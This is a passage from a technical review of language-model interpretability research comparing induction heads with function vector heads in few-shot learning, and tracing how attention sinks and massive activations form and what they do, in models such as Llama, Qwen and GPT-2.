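They repeated this for every head and many tasks, and selected the ten heads with the largest average effect. The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is the function vector for that task. Yin and Steinhardt later added such vectors to shuffled prompts and restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly all of their models. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found, by patching between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, that the selected heads are the same for both formats.

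On few-shot prompts, function vector heads attend much like induction heads, so researchers can confuse the two in an ablation, although not all function vector heads show prefix matching on other repeated text. Yin and Steinhardt examined the overlap in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. Still, the top function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on function vector score.

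They removed between 1% and 20% of heads by mean ablation and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. They had not used any of these tasks to select the function vector heads. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova, but removing function vector heads lowered it further. They then repeated the experiment, but kept the top 2% of function vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function vector heads still lowered it a lot. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

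The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type had no clear effect beyond that of removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues saw in small models. However, Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and held all attention patterns fixed, whereas Yin and Steinhardt removed many heads together.

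These results can explain Crosbie and Shutova's. Crosbie and Shutova didn't measure function vector scores, so their top 1% of heads may have included some that act as both induction heads and function vector heads. The control for overlap shows that larger models can learn in context without the heads that only do induction. It doesn't show which role matters in the heads that have both, so those heads may still use matching and copying to work out the task.

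The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because a function vector score measures how much a head improves few-shot answers, while an induction score measures where a head attends in random text. The function vector score should therefore be better at picking out heads that matter for few-shot answers. Testing on new tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

### Copying words as well as tokens

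Some of the disagreement may come from treating all copying as the same. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words, such as "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output from the position just before the word repeats, patched it into a prompt without the earlier copy, and measured the probability of "ax" one token later. A head that raises this probability has probably copied more than "w". To find heads that copy single tokens, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next one.

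The tests covered Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Token-level heads attend to the next token, as induction heads do, while concept-level heads attend to the end of the next word. The rankings of the two types had few top heads in common.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words, each followed by the same list in another form, and mean-ablated the top heads from each ranking. In Llama-2-7B, removing token-level heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense, but not its ability to translate or produce synonyms and antonyms. Removing concept-level heads damaged performance on those three tasks, but the model could still copy nonsense. It could copy English words after either ablation, presumably because it could use the other type of head. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Each ablation acts as a control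 for the other, since general damage from removing heads would affect both kinds of task.

The models' mistakes also fit this account. With 32 token-level heads removed, about 3% of the total, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. Llama-3-8B turned a short Python loop into a single line that does the same thing. These are selected examples, but random damage would be unlikely to leave the meaning intact.

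Concept-level heads and function vector heads do different things in translation. Patching the top 80 concept-level heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one made Llama-2-7B produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching function vector heads instead changed the output language and kept the meaning. The two groups overlap, though, and in each Llama model the same head ranks first on both scores.

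Llama-3-8B loses most of its few-shot accuracy in one study but still translates in another, although both studies remove heads that copy tokens. The studies don't rank the heads identically, but the choice of task probably explains more of the difference in results. Sorting letters into "Foo" and "Bar" requires the model to retrieve an arbitrary token from the prompt, whereas it can translate a word using the word's meaning.

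### Training with less copying

A trained model that can do few-shot tasks without its induction heads might still have needed them to learn how. Yin and Steinhardt tracked the Pythia models through 143,000 training steps. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000. Many of them first had high induction scores, which then fell, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

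Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step towards learning the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, function vector heads may still do induction as well as other things, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. Neither explanation fits all the evidence, because some function vector heads never had high induction scores, and removing the ones with low induction scores still hurts performance.

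In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether in-context learning needs induction by reducing how much training rewards copying. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context, such as the second B in A B C A B. These made up 31.7% of tokens. They call the method Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once.

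By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain this. After 5,000 steps, copying accuracy was 13.3% for the Hapax model, 93.7% for the ordinary model, and 93.5% for a model that Şahin and colleagues trained with the same number of tokens left out at random.

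They then tested few-shot learning with five examples. Because some tasks have only a few possible answers, the right one often appears in the examples by chance, so they also ran a version where the examples never included it.

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
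| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Sentiment, with the answer kept out of the examples | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Choosing the first of three words (extractive) | 94.9% | 19.1% |

Abstractive few-shot learning clearly survived. When the examples did not include the answer, it appeared at about the same time in both models. Function vector heads still formed and mattered. These results are evidence against the idea that few-shot learning needs the usual sudden rise of induction heads.

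On the sentiment task, an ordinary model got 64.6% right when the correct label could appear among the examples and almost none right when it couldn't, which shows how much it can rely on copying a label. Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks also allow this copying, so it makes sense that removing induction heads hurt performance so much.

The Hapax model's advantage when the answer is missing calls for some caution, though. Its training loss counted only tokens that had not yet followed the preceding token in that context. A model can lower this loss by avoiding repeats, so Hapax training probably teaches the model not to copy, as well as removing the incentive to copy. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two in the ordinary model. The matching half of the induction circuit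 may therefore have survived in a weaker form and with a different use.

A stricter version also left out tokens that completed pairs similar to earlier ones. Copying fell by 89%, and the average on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out. Since this version excluded more than half of all tokens, the drop could equally be due to less training or less copying. Şahin and colleagues had earlier tried penalising the prefix matching pattern, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. Their main results come from one run per method, though two further runs and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

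Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite and added text in which copying improves prediction. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and inserted sequences of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. These sequences initially preceded half of the natural texts, and that share fell steadily to zero. The total computation stayed the same.

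In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than they did without the added text. Few-shot scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed at any size. On simpler tasks, including several of those used by Todd and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. It also had the higher induction scores at that size, so the experiment gives little evidence about what stronger induction heads would do in larger models.

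Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction head from every layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, accuracy on the simpler tasks fell by 19.5% of its original value, compared with 4.0% when they removed random heads. In the model trained with added copying text, the drops were 14.5% and 2.6%. The added text seems to have made the model less dependent on its top induction heads. However, they did not exclude function vector heads, so they may have removed some of those too.

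### What remains of the 2022 claim

The claim is best supported for the token-loss difference, the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, but that measure is narrower than it looks. In the Hapax model, it got worse during training while abstractive few-shot learning improved. When Şahin and colleagues excluded tokens that copying could predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement, and the two models did not differ significantly. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore mostly reflects the copying of repeated pairs, which induction heads do by definition.

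The measure can also hide contributions from other heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations that spare the overlap in three models of the 3-billion-parameter class. One was an ordinary model, one grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one applied a block of eight layers twice. In all three, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for the token-loss difference, but not for few-shot performance.

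They also plotted how much the loss rose at each position when 9% of heads were removed. Removing function vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions, whereas the increase from removing induction heads grew along the text. The token-loss difference subtracts a late loss from an early one, so a constant rise cancels out. In the ordinary model, function vector heads mattered more even for late tokens, although the token-loss difference suggests the reverse. In the other two models, induction heads eventually mattered more at late positions, and removing many of them also reduced few-shot performance more than in the ordinary model. How much a model relies on induction heads thus depends partly on how its layers were built up.

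The ablations support the claim that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning when the model has to retrieve a label or continue a pattern from the prompt, but not the stronger claim that they account for most few-shot learning in large models. Function vector heads matter more on abstractive tasks, and concept-level heads account for much of the performance when the task depends on a word's meaning.

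Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads might match and copy things that are similar rather than identical. Concept-level heads come close to this, so one could count them as induction heads in a broader sense. But many would fail the test on repeated random tokens that Olsson and colleagues used to define the term. The evidence that token-level induction heads cause few-shot learning also doesn't necessarily apply to concept-level heads.

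## How the first token comes to attract attention (2024 to 2026)

The experiments with deleted first tokens showed how much some models depend on attention sinks. Since 2024, several groups have used models' weights to trace how the first token comes to attract so much attention. In Llama and Qwen models, an early MLP adds a few extremely large values to the first token's vector. Normalisation then makes this vector nearly the same in every text, and many heads learn queries that match it. GPT-2 uses a somewhat different circuit. Models trained in ways that prevent the large values still develop sinks.

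### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short text were massive activations, always in the same two channels. These activations appeared suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

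In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, only the first token has massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break also has them, and in Mixtral-8x7B, so do other punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of". Attention concentrates on the same tokens. From layer 3 of Llama-2-7B onwards, it goes mostly to the two tokens with massive activations, so the first token isn't always the only sink.

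Llama-2-13B has two massive activations. Setting both to zero in a single layer raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, about as bad as when Xiao and colleagues deleted the first tokens from the same model's cache. Zeroing two values of ordinary size did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average values left perplexity at 4.88, so the model needs them, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

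Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as a constant bias. Heads attend to the tokens that have them and add nearly the same vector at every position. To test this, they trained a GPT-2 model in which every head had an extra learned key and value that didn't belong to any token. This model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations, but a model with a dedicated sink token still had them.

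### What strengthens or weakens sinks in training

Gu and colleagues trained many small Llama-style models to find out when sinks appear. In their standard setup, which used 5 billion tokens of text, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after the model had trained on 1 to 2 billion tokens.

A lower learning rate delayed and weakened the sinks, even with extra training steps. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, raised the sink rate from 15% without it to 41% at a setting of 0.5. At a setting of 5, the sink rate was almost zero, but the model learned very little. Batch size made no difference.

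Sun, Canziani and colleagues found similar effects of learning rate and weight decay in models with 7 billion parameters. They suggest that the sink rate indicates how well optimisation is going, but it is not a reliable indicator. In one of their runs, ending training with a higher learning rate increased the sink rate from 46% to 57% but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. In Gu and colleagues' models, the weight decay that produced the most sinks also increased the loss.

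The training data affect both whether a sink forms and where. The sinks disappeared when Gu and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on a small, repeated set of texts. Replacing the first token of every training text with a random one raised the sink rate from 18% to 27%. When the first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second. It also moved to the second or third position when that position always held the same token. The type of position encoding mattered much less, and even a model without position encoding had a sink rate of 20%.

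The attention function had the clearest effect. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a separate weight between 0 and 1, so the weights don't have to sum to one. The sink rate fell from 18% to 0.4%, and the loss improved slightly. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so that the weights summed to one again, the sink rate was 30%. The constraint on the sum therefore matters more than the shape of the function. In models with a billion parameters, switching to the sigmoid reduced the sink rate from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10, and the sigmoid model had no massive activations.

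Gu and colleagues also gave every head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. Nearly three quarters of heads had their sink at this key, and none had one at the first token. As the researchers made the fixed value larger, the sink moved back to the first token. This fits Xiao and colleagues' conjecture that sinks absorb spare attention.

### How an early MLP produces the large values

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the formation of a sink in Llama and Qwen models step by step. It starts with the causal mask. Because the first token can attend only to itself, the output of the whole attention block at that position reduces to

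$$\sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\, x_1$$

where $x_1$ is the first token's rescaled vector and the sum runs over heads. This is a fixed linear map. At later positions the output depends on the surrounding text, but at the first position the model can learn to push almost any token in one particular direction.

An MLP in one of the next layers amplifies that direction. In Llama models, an MLP block computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\bigr)$$

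where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. For the first token in Llama-2-7B, it changes its input so little that one can leave it out. Each output is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $x$, so it is quadratic in $x$. For an output channel $k$ with massive activations,

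$$\text{MLP}(x)_k \approx x^\top S_k\, x \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

The matrix $S_k$ combines the three weight matrices and has one dominant eigenvalue, $\lambda_k$. The MLP amplifies the direction of the corresponding eigenvector, $s$. The angle between $x$ and $s$ is $\theta$, and the number of channels, $d$, equals the squared length of $x$ after rescaling. When $d = 4{,}096$, the output is about $10\lambda_k$ if $\cos\theta = 0.05$ and $1{,}024\lambda_k$ if $\cos\theta = 0.5$.

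Only a few channels have such a large eigenvalue, and they all share nearly the same $s$, so the large values appear together in nearly fixed proportions. They persist because most later blocks add very little to these channels. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

To test how much the token's identity matters, Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item in the first position of the input to seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of items produced massive activations there, and most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values. Items rarely produced massive activations at later positions. Full stops and line breaks can do so because, in the early layers, many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, which makes them similar to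 the first token, which can attend only to itself.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked the assumption about SiLU in six models and found it approximately true in only one, Llama-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the vectors before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of just 0.23. The amplification can still be quadratic. Mao and colleagues proved that the MLP's output grows in proportion to $c^2$ if one input channel has a large enough value $c$. SiLU then only selects which neurons contribute. In Llama-3.2-1B, a single neuron produces almost all of this growth, and its output weights have the pattern of a massive activation.

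They also argue that a single input channel controls the process. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, the first token had a value of 8.8 in this channel and less than 2 in all others. When they overwrote the value with −7.5 or less, the massive activations disappeared, and average attention to the first token in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. Some of the remaining attention is due to the short test sentences, which inflate such averages. When they set the channel to zero, or even to −2.5, attention stayed near 0.89. The sink therefore doesn't require the unusually large positive value, although a strongly negative one can switch it off. Perhaps the other channels are enough to produce a smaller activation that still dominates after normalisation.

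### How normalisation turns them into a sink

Before each attention block, RMSNorm rescales every token's vector to a length of $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 in Llama-2-7B. The two massive activations at this model's first token average 2,557 and −1,507, so the vector has a length of about 2,968, and rescaling multiplies every value by 64/2,968. The massive activations become about 55 and −32, while a typical other value shrinks from 0.2 to 0.004, so nearly all the information about which token came first becomes too small to matter. An ordinary token's vector has the same length after rescaling, but that length comes from many channels instead of two.

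If $a$ and $b$ are the two channels with massive activations, the first token's key in any head is approximately

$$k_1 = W_K x_1 \approx x_{1,a}\,W_K e_a + x_{1,b}\,W_K e_b$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ pick out the columns of $W_K$ for those channels. The numbers $x_{1,a}$ and $x_{1,b}$ hardly vary between texts, so the key hardly varies either. A head can therefore learn queries that match this one key, whatever the text is about. The first token's value vector is nearly constant for the same reason, and the head can learn to make it small.

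According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a head has a sink when the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. They illustrate this with two-dimensional plots of one sink head and one other head, which is thin evidence. Gu and colleagues' measurements in Llama 3 8B support the claim more directly. The first token's key was shorter than the others, which would lower its score, but its angle to the queries was small enough that it still scored higher.

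Normalisation also explains why larger activations don't necessarily mean stronger sinks. Once two channels dominate the vector, making them ten times larger barely changes the normalised vector. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink rate fell from 46% to 34%.

### Sinks without massive activations

To find out which parts of this process are necessary, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one feature at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave any token in the first half of a 64-token text more than 30% of its attention on average.

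| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
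| Gate on each head that depends on the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head with a fixed setting | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss counted only from position 2,048 onwards | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

All three changes to normalisation greatly reduced the largest activation, but the sink rate stayed between 42% and 61%, so sinks don't require massive activations. This is consistent with the experiments in which editing or deleting massive activations disrupts a trained model, because that model learned to build its sinks from them. A model that can't produce them learns another method. When the researchers replaced normalisation with a function that limits each value separately, the model still used the first token as a sink, but they did not work out how.

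The particular kind of MLP isn't necessary either. The sink rate was 69% with the simpler two-layer MLP of the original Transformer, 59% with a single linear layer, and 74% when more attention layers replaced the MLPs. The last two designs had smaller peaks, of 688 and 637, because they built up the large values over several layers.

Larger heads have more dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from the other keys. With 32 heads per layer, increasing the dimension of each head from 8 to 128 raised the sink rate steadily from 4% to 46%, but it also made the attention block larger. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues held the total size fixed by using more heads when each was smaller, the sink rate was already 31% at a dimension of 16 and 41% at 32. Head size matters, but the first comparison exaggerates its effect above 16 dimensions.

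A gate multiplies attention output by a learned factor, which lets the model reduce a head's contribution without a sink. The sink rate fell to 6% when each head had its own gate and the gate's value depended on the current token's vector. It stayed at 31% when all heads shared one such gate, and above 40% when the gates were fixed. The ability to turn down individual heads depending on the text therefore seems to replace the sink.

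When training counted the loss only from position 1,024 onward, the sink rate dropped from 46% to 13%, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. However, they measured the sink rate on texts of 64 tokens, and these models had never learned to make predictions at such early positions. The models might still have sinks further into a text.

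Most of the evidence suggests that massive activations usually serve to produce sinks. They shrink or disappear when a model is given an extra key, sigmoid attention or a suitable gate, each of which makes a sink at the first token unnecessary. The models trained only on later positions are an exception, unless they have sinks in longer texts.

### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 differs from Llama in ways that matter for this process. Besides using learned position vectors, it adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to each head's queries. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, expanded the attention score in the 124-million-parameter model and found that one term favours the first token:

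$$b_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

This term depends on the token a head might attend to, $j$, but not on the token it attends from. It is unusually large for the first token in most heads of the deeper layers. The first layer's MLP gives the first token's vector extremely large values in three channels. Later heads' key weights map these channels to a direction that closely matches the query bias $b_Q$, so the first token gets a higher attention score from every later position.

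Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, including prose, mathematics and code. The table shows the average attention to the first token from tokens in the second half of each text, in layers 4 to 11 (counting from one). Evenly spread attention would give 0.034.

| Intervention | Attention to the first token |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove all query biases | 0.251 |
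| Zero the key weights for the three channels | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's embedding but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP's versions of the first two position vectors | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the original position vectors | 0.557 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |

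The first token's position vector is essential to the sink, while the token's identity hardly matters. Both swaps change the first MLP's output, but only swapping the transformed vectors removes the sink from the first position. So later layers rely on the MLP's transformation of the position vector rather than on the vector itself. The query biases matter less, since without them the first token still gets over seven times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute.

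None of the three parts is necessary in general. Llama models have sinks without query biases, and sinks also formed in Gu and colleagues' model without position encoding and in the 7-billion-parameter model without MLPs. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures build sinks with different circuits. In both GPT-2 and Llama, however, an early MLP writes large values to a few channels and the heads' keys read them. The two circuits differ mainly in how the MLP detects the first token, which it does from a learned position vector in GPT-2 and from the effect of a token attending only to itself in Llama.

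### Repeated tokens

Llama models detect the first token indirectly, so they can misidentify other tokens as the first. If every visible token is the same, a head averages equal values, so its output is the same as for a single token. Rotary position embeddings don't prevent this, since they affect only queries and keys.

Gu and colleagues proved that, in models with this kind of position encoding, every position has the same hidden state when a text consists of one token repeated. All positions then have massive activations, and attention spreads over them. The sink rate at the first token was 0% in the Llama and Mistral models tested, but 62% in GPT-2 XL, whose position vectors distinguish the first token from its copies.

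*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) showed that something similar happens when other text precedes the repeated token. As the number of repeats grows, the other text gets a smaller share of attention, and the last copy's vector approaches that of the same token on its own. The first attention layer then marks the copies like a first token, and one or two neurons in an early MLP amplify them. The copies become attention sinks, which the paper links to models' tendency to drift into unrelated text when repeating a word many times. In Llama 2, not every token has this effect.

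Yona and colleagues found the neurons by looking for the largest contributions to the first token's vector. Removing these neurons reduced the large values. In Llama-2-7B, they are the same two neurons that Mao and colleagues later identified from the MLP's weights.

### Hidden states before the sink forms

Sinks don't always form at the same depth, even within one model. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) asked whether a prompt's hidden states show that a sink is about to appear. They counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads put more than 0.3 of their attention on the first token, averaged over later positions. They then compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, so that depth alone couldn't predict whether a sink was about to form.

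They arranged the hidden states in a matrix with one row per token, subtracted the average row, and computed the singular values, which measure how the differences between tokens are distributed over directions. Adding the singular values to current attention improved predictions of which prompts would soon form a sink. In the strictest comparison, average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) rose by 0.107 for sinks forming within two layers and by 0.053 within three, but did not rise within four. The improvement varied between sets of prompts, and in a new set for Qwen3 it was not clearly different from zero.

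A massive activation would make one singular value dominate, so the method might have detected only the early MLP's work. Yang and Song found that a few measures of extreme activations explained only part of the improvement, while broader measures of activation across the hidden states explained most of it. The order of events in Qwen3 also suggests that something else was involved. The sink formed at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for forty, but the largest activation jumped at layer 6 in both groups. For the ten early prompts, the sink came before the jump, although an earlier rise too small to meet their strict criterion could have preceded it.

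They also changed the singular values directly after a layer computed its attention, then measured the sinks in later layers. Compared with random changes of the same size, the chosen change weakened sinks slightly in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The hidden states' overall geometry can therefore influence sinks, but no single change consistently promotes them.

The study covers only models in which the sink forms at different layers for different prompts. In Llama and Gemma, the sink appears too early to leave layers for comparison. When Qwen3 was given 500 prompts of 256 tokens, the sink formed at the same layer in 499 of them, so the variation may occur mostly with short prompts. The account based on an early MLP remains the more detailed explanation for Llama.

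## What attention to the first token does for a model (2024 to 2026)

Models form attention sinks in different ways, and when a change to the architecture rules out one way, they often learn another. Sinks therefore probably do something useful. The oldest explanation, Clark and colleagues' "no-op", is that a sink lets a head do nothing. Since 2024, researchers have examined this idea in small models, extended it from single heads to whole networks, and proved that some heads can't work without a sink. Others argue that certain sinks carry information.

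### An off switch for single heads

In the worked example of an induction head on BOS A B A, a match scored 5 and every other token scored 0. At full attention, the head raised the logit of the token it attended to by 4. The example here also assumes that BOS has a value vector of zero, and compares BOS A B A with BOS A B C, which contains no match.

| Text | Score of BOS | Attention to BOS | Attention to B | What the head adds |
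| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOS A B A (match at B) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.98 | 3.92 to the logit of B |
| BOS A B A (match at B) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 3.48 to the logit of B |
| BOS A B C (no match) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 each to A, B and C |
| BOS A B C (no match) | 3 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.17 each to A, B and C |

The sink reduces the head's useful output by 11% and its useless output by 83%. A BOS score of 3 is enough only in a very short text. Among 500 tokens with no match, it would give BOS just 4% of the attention. BOS would need a score of about 8 to get back to 87%, and a real match would then need about 10.

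In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) built a task, Bigram-Backcopy, in which a head is useful only some of the time. Each character normally follows the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, but after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character repeats the one before that trigger, so "he" continues with "h". They trained a Transformer with one layer and one head. The MLP learned the letter pairs, and the head learned to copy. At a trigger, the head attended to the character before it. Everywhere else it attended mostly to BOS, which had the shortest value vector. When they removed the head, copying became worse than random guessing, but the letter-pair predictions were as good as before.

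Guo and colleagues explain the sink by two effects that strengthen each other. If BOS has a small value vector, moving attention to it reduces the head's unwanted output, so training raises its attention score. The more attention BOS gets, the more its value vector affects the output, so training shrinks that vector. They proved that in a simplified model with a small constant value vector, the score of BOS grows like half the logarithm of training time, so training 100 times longer adds only about 2.3 to the score. In the experiment, the model had nearly mastered the task after 1,000 steps, but the sink kept getting stronger until around step 100,000.

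They found a similar head in Llama-2-7B. On program code, head 25 of layer 16 attends to various tokens, and removing it clearly raises the loss. On Wikipedia text, it attends to the first token, and removing it barely changes the loss. They chose this head because its behaviour is easy to describe, and say that many others also switch on and off with the context. The two effects appeared together in saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, though only on one short prompt. In layer 24, total attention to the first token and a full stop rose above 90%, while the value vectors of both shrank.

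They point out that their theory also allows a stable solution without a sink, although training led to strong sinks. In that solution, BOS gets little attention, and its value vector cancels whatever the head writes from the other tokens. This seems to work only because the theory assumes that every text contains the same characters in the same numbers. In real text, the amount to cancel keeps changing, so one fixed vector can't match it.

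### A limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues also describe sinks as a way for heads to do almost nothing. For example, a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. BOS has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest. But their main argument is that having many inactive heads helps the whole network. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and sinks slow the process by which repeated averaging can make all positions alike.

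To make the argument precise, they bound how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect position $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{jk} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{jk} + \frac{\delta_{jk}}{H}$$

A path lists the positions through which the change could travel, one per layer. Each factor $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of the $H$ heads' attention weights and a term for the change staying at the same position ($\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise). The constant $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change.

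Suppose there is one head per layer, $C$ is 1, and every later token gives BOS a share $s$ of its attention. BOS can't see the later tokens, so changes in them can't reach other tokens through it. Summing the bound over all tokens except BOS gives $(2-s)^L$. With ten layers, this is 613 if $s$ is 0.1 and 6.2 if $s$ is 0.8. Including BOS, the total is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ in both cases. The sink therefore leaves the total sensitivity unchanged but moves most of it to a token that is the same in every text. The formula is only a guide, because it leaves out how the change affects the attention weights.

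To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed single words in prompts for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's vectors when the prompt had no BOS token. Removing BOS also made the attention patterns smoother and, on long prompts, made the vectors at different positions more alike. These results match the prediction. However, Gemma was always trained with BOS, so removing it may disrupt the model in several ways, and the greater sensitivity could be one effect of that disruption.

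Their training runs avoid this problem. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length and keeping the number of tokens per update the same. Almost no sinks formed with contexts of 128 tokens, and more formed with longer contexts, while the losses were similar. This supports the mixing argument, but the off-switch account predicts the same result, since BOS needs a higher score in a longer text to get the same share of attention. All the runs also stopped at 5 billion tokens, when the sinks were still growing, so longer contexts may partly make sinks form sooner.

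The comparison of large models does even less to isolate the effect of depth. At a threshold of 0.8, the sink rate is 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. But depth, width and total size all increase together, with layers rising from 32 to 80 to 126 and heads per layer from 32 to 64 to 128, and Barbero and colleagues can only assume that the three models had similar training. More heads could also mean more specialised heads, which would be inactive more often. Testing the mixing argument would require models that differ only in depth.

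They also varied how training texts begin, again using 120-million-parameter models but training them on 30 billion tokens. Tokens could attend across document boundaries in some runs and only within their own document in others.

| Training | Test text starts with BOS | Sink rate (threshold 0.3) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across documents, no BOS | No | 65% | 2.70 |
| Across documents, BOS always first | Yes | 91% | 2.69 |
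| Across documents, BOS always first | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Within documents, no BOS | No | 28% | 2.67 |
| Within documents, BOS before each | Yes | 83% | 2.67 |
| Within documents, BOS before each | No | 50% | 2.68 |

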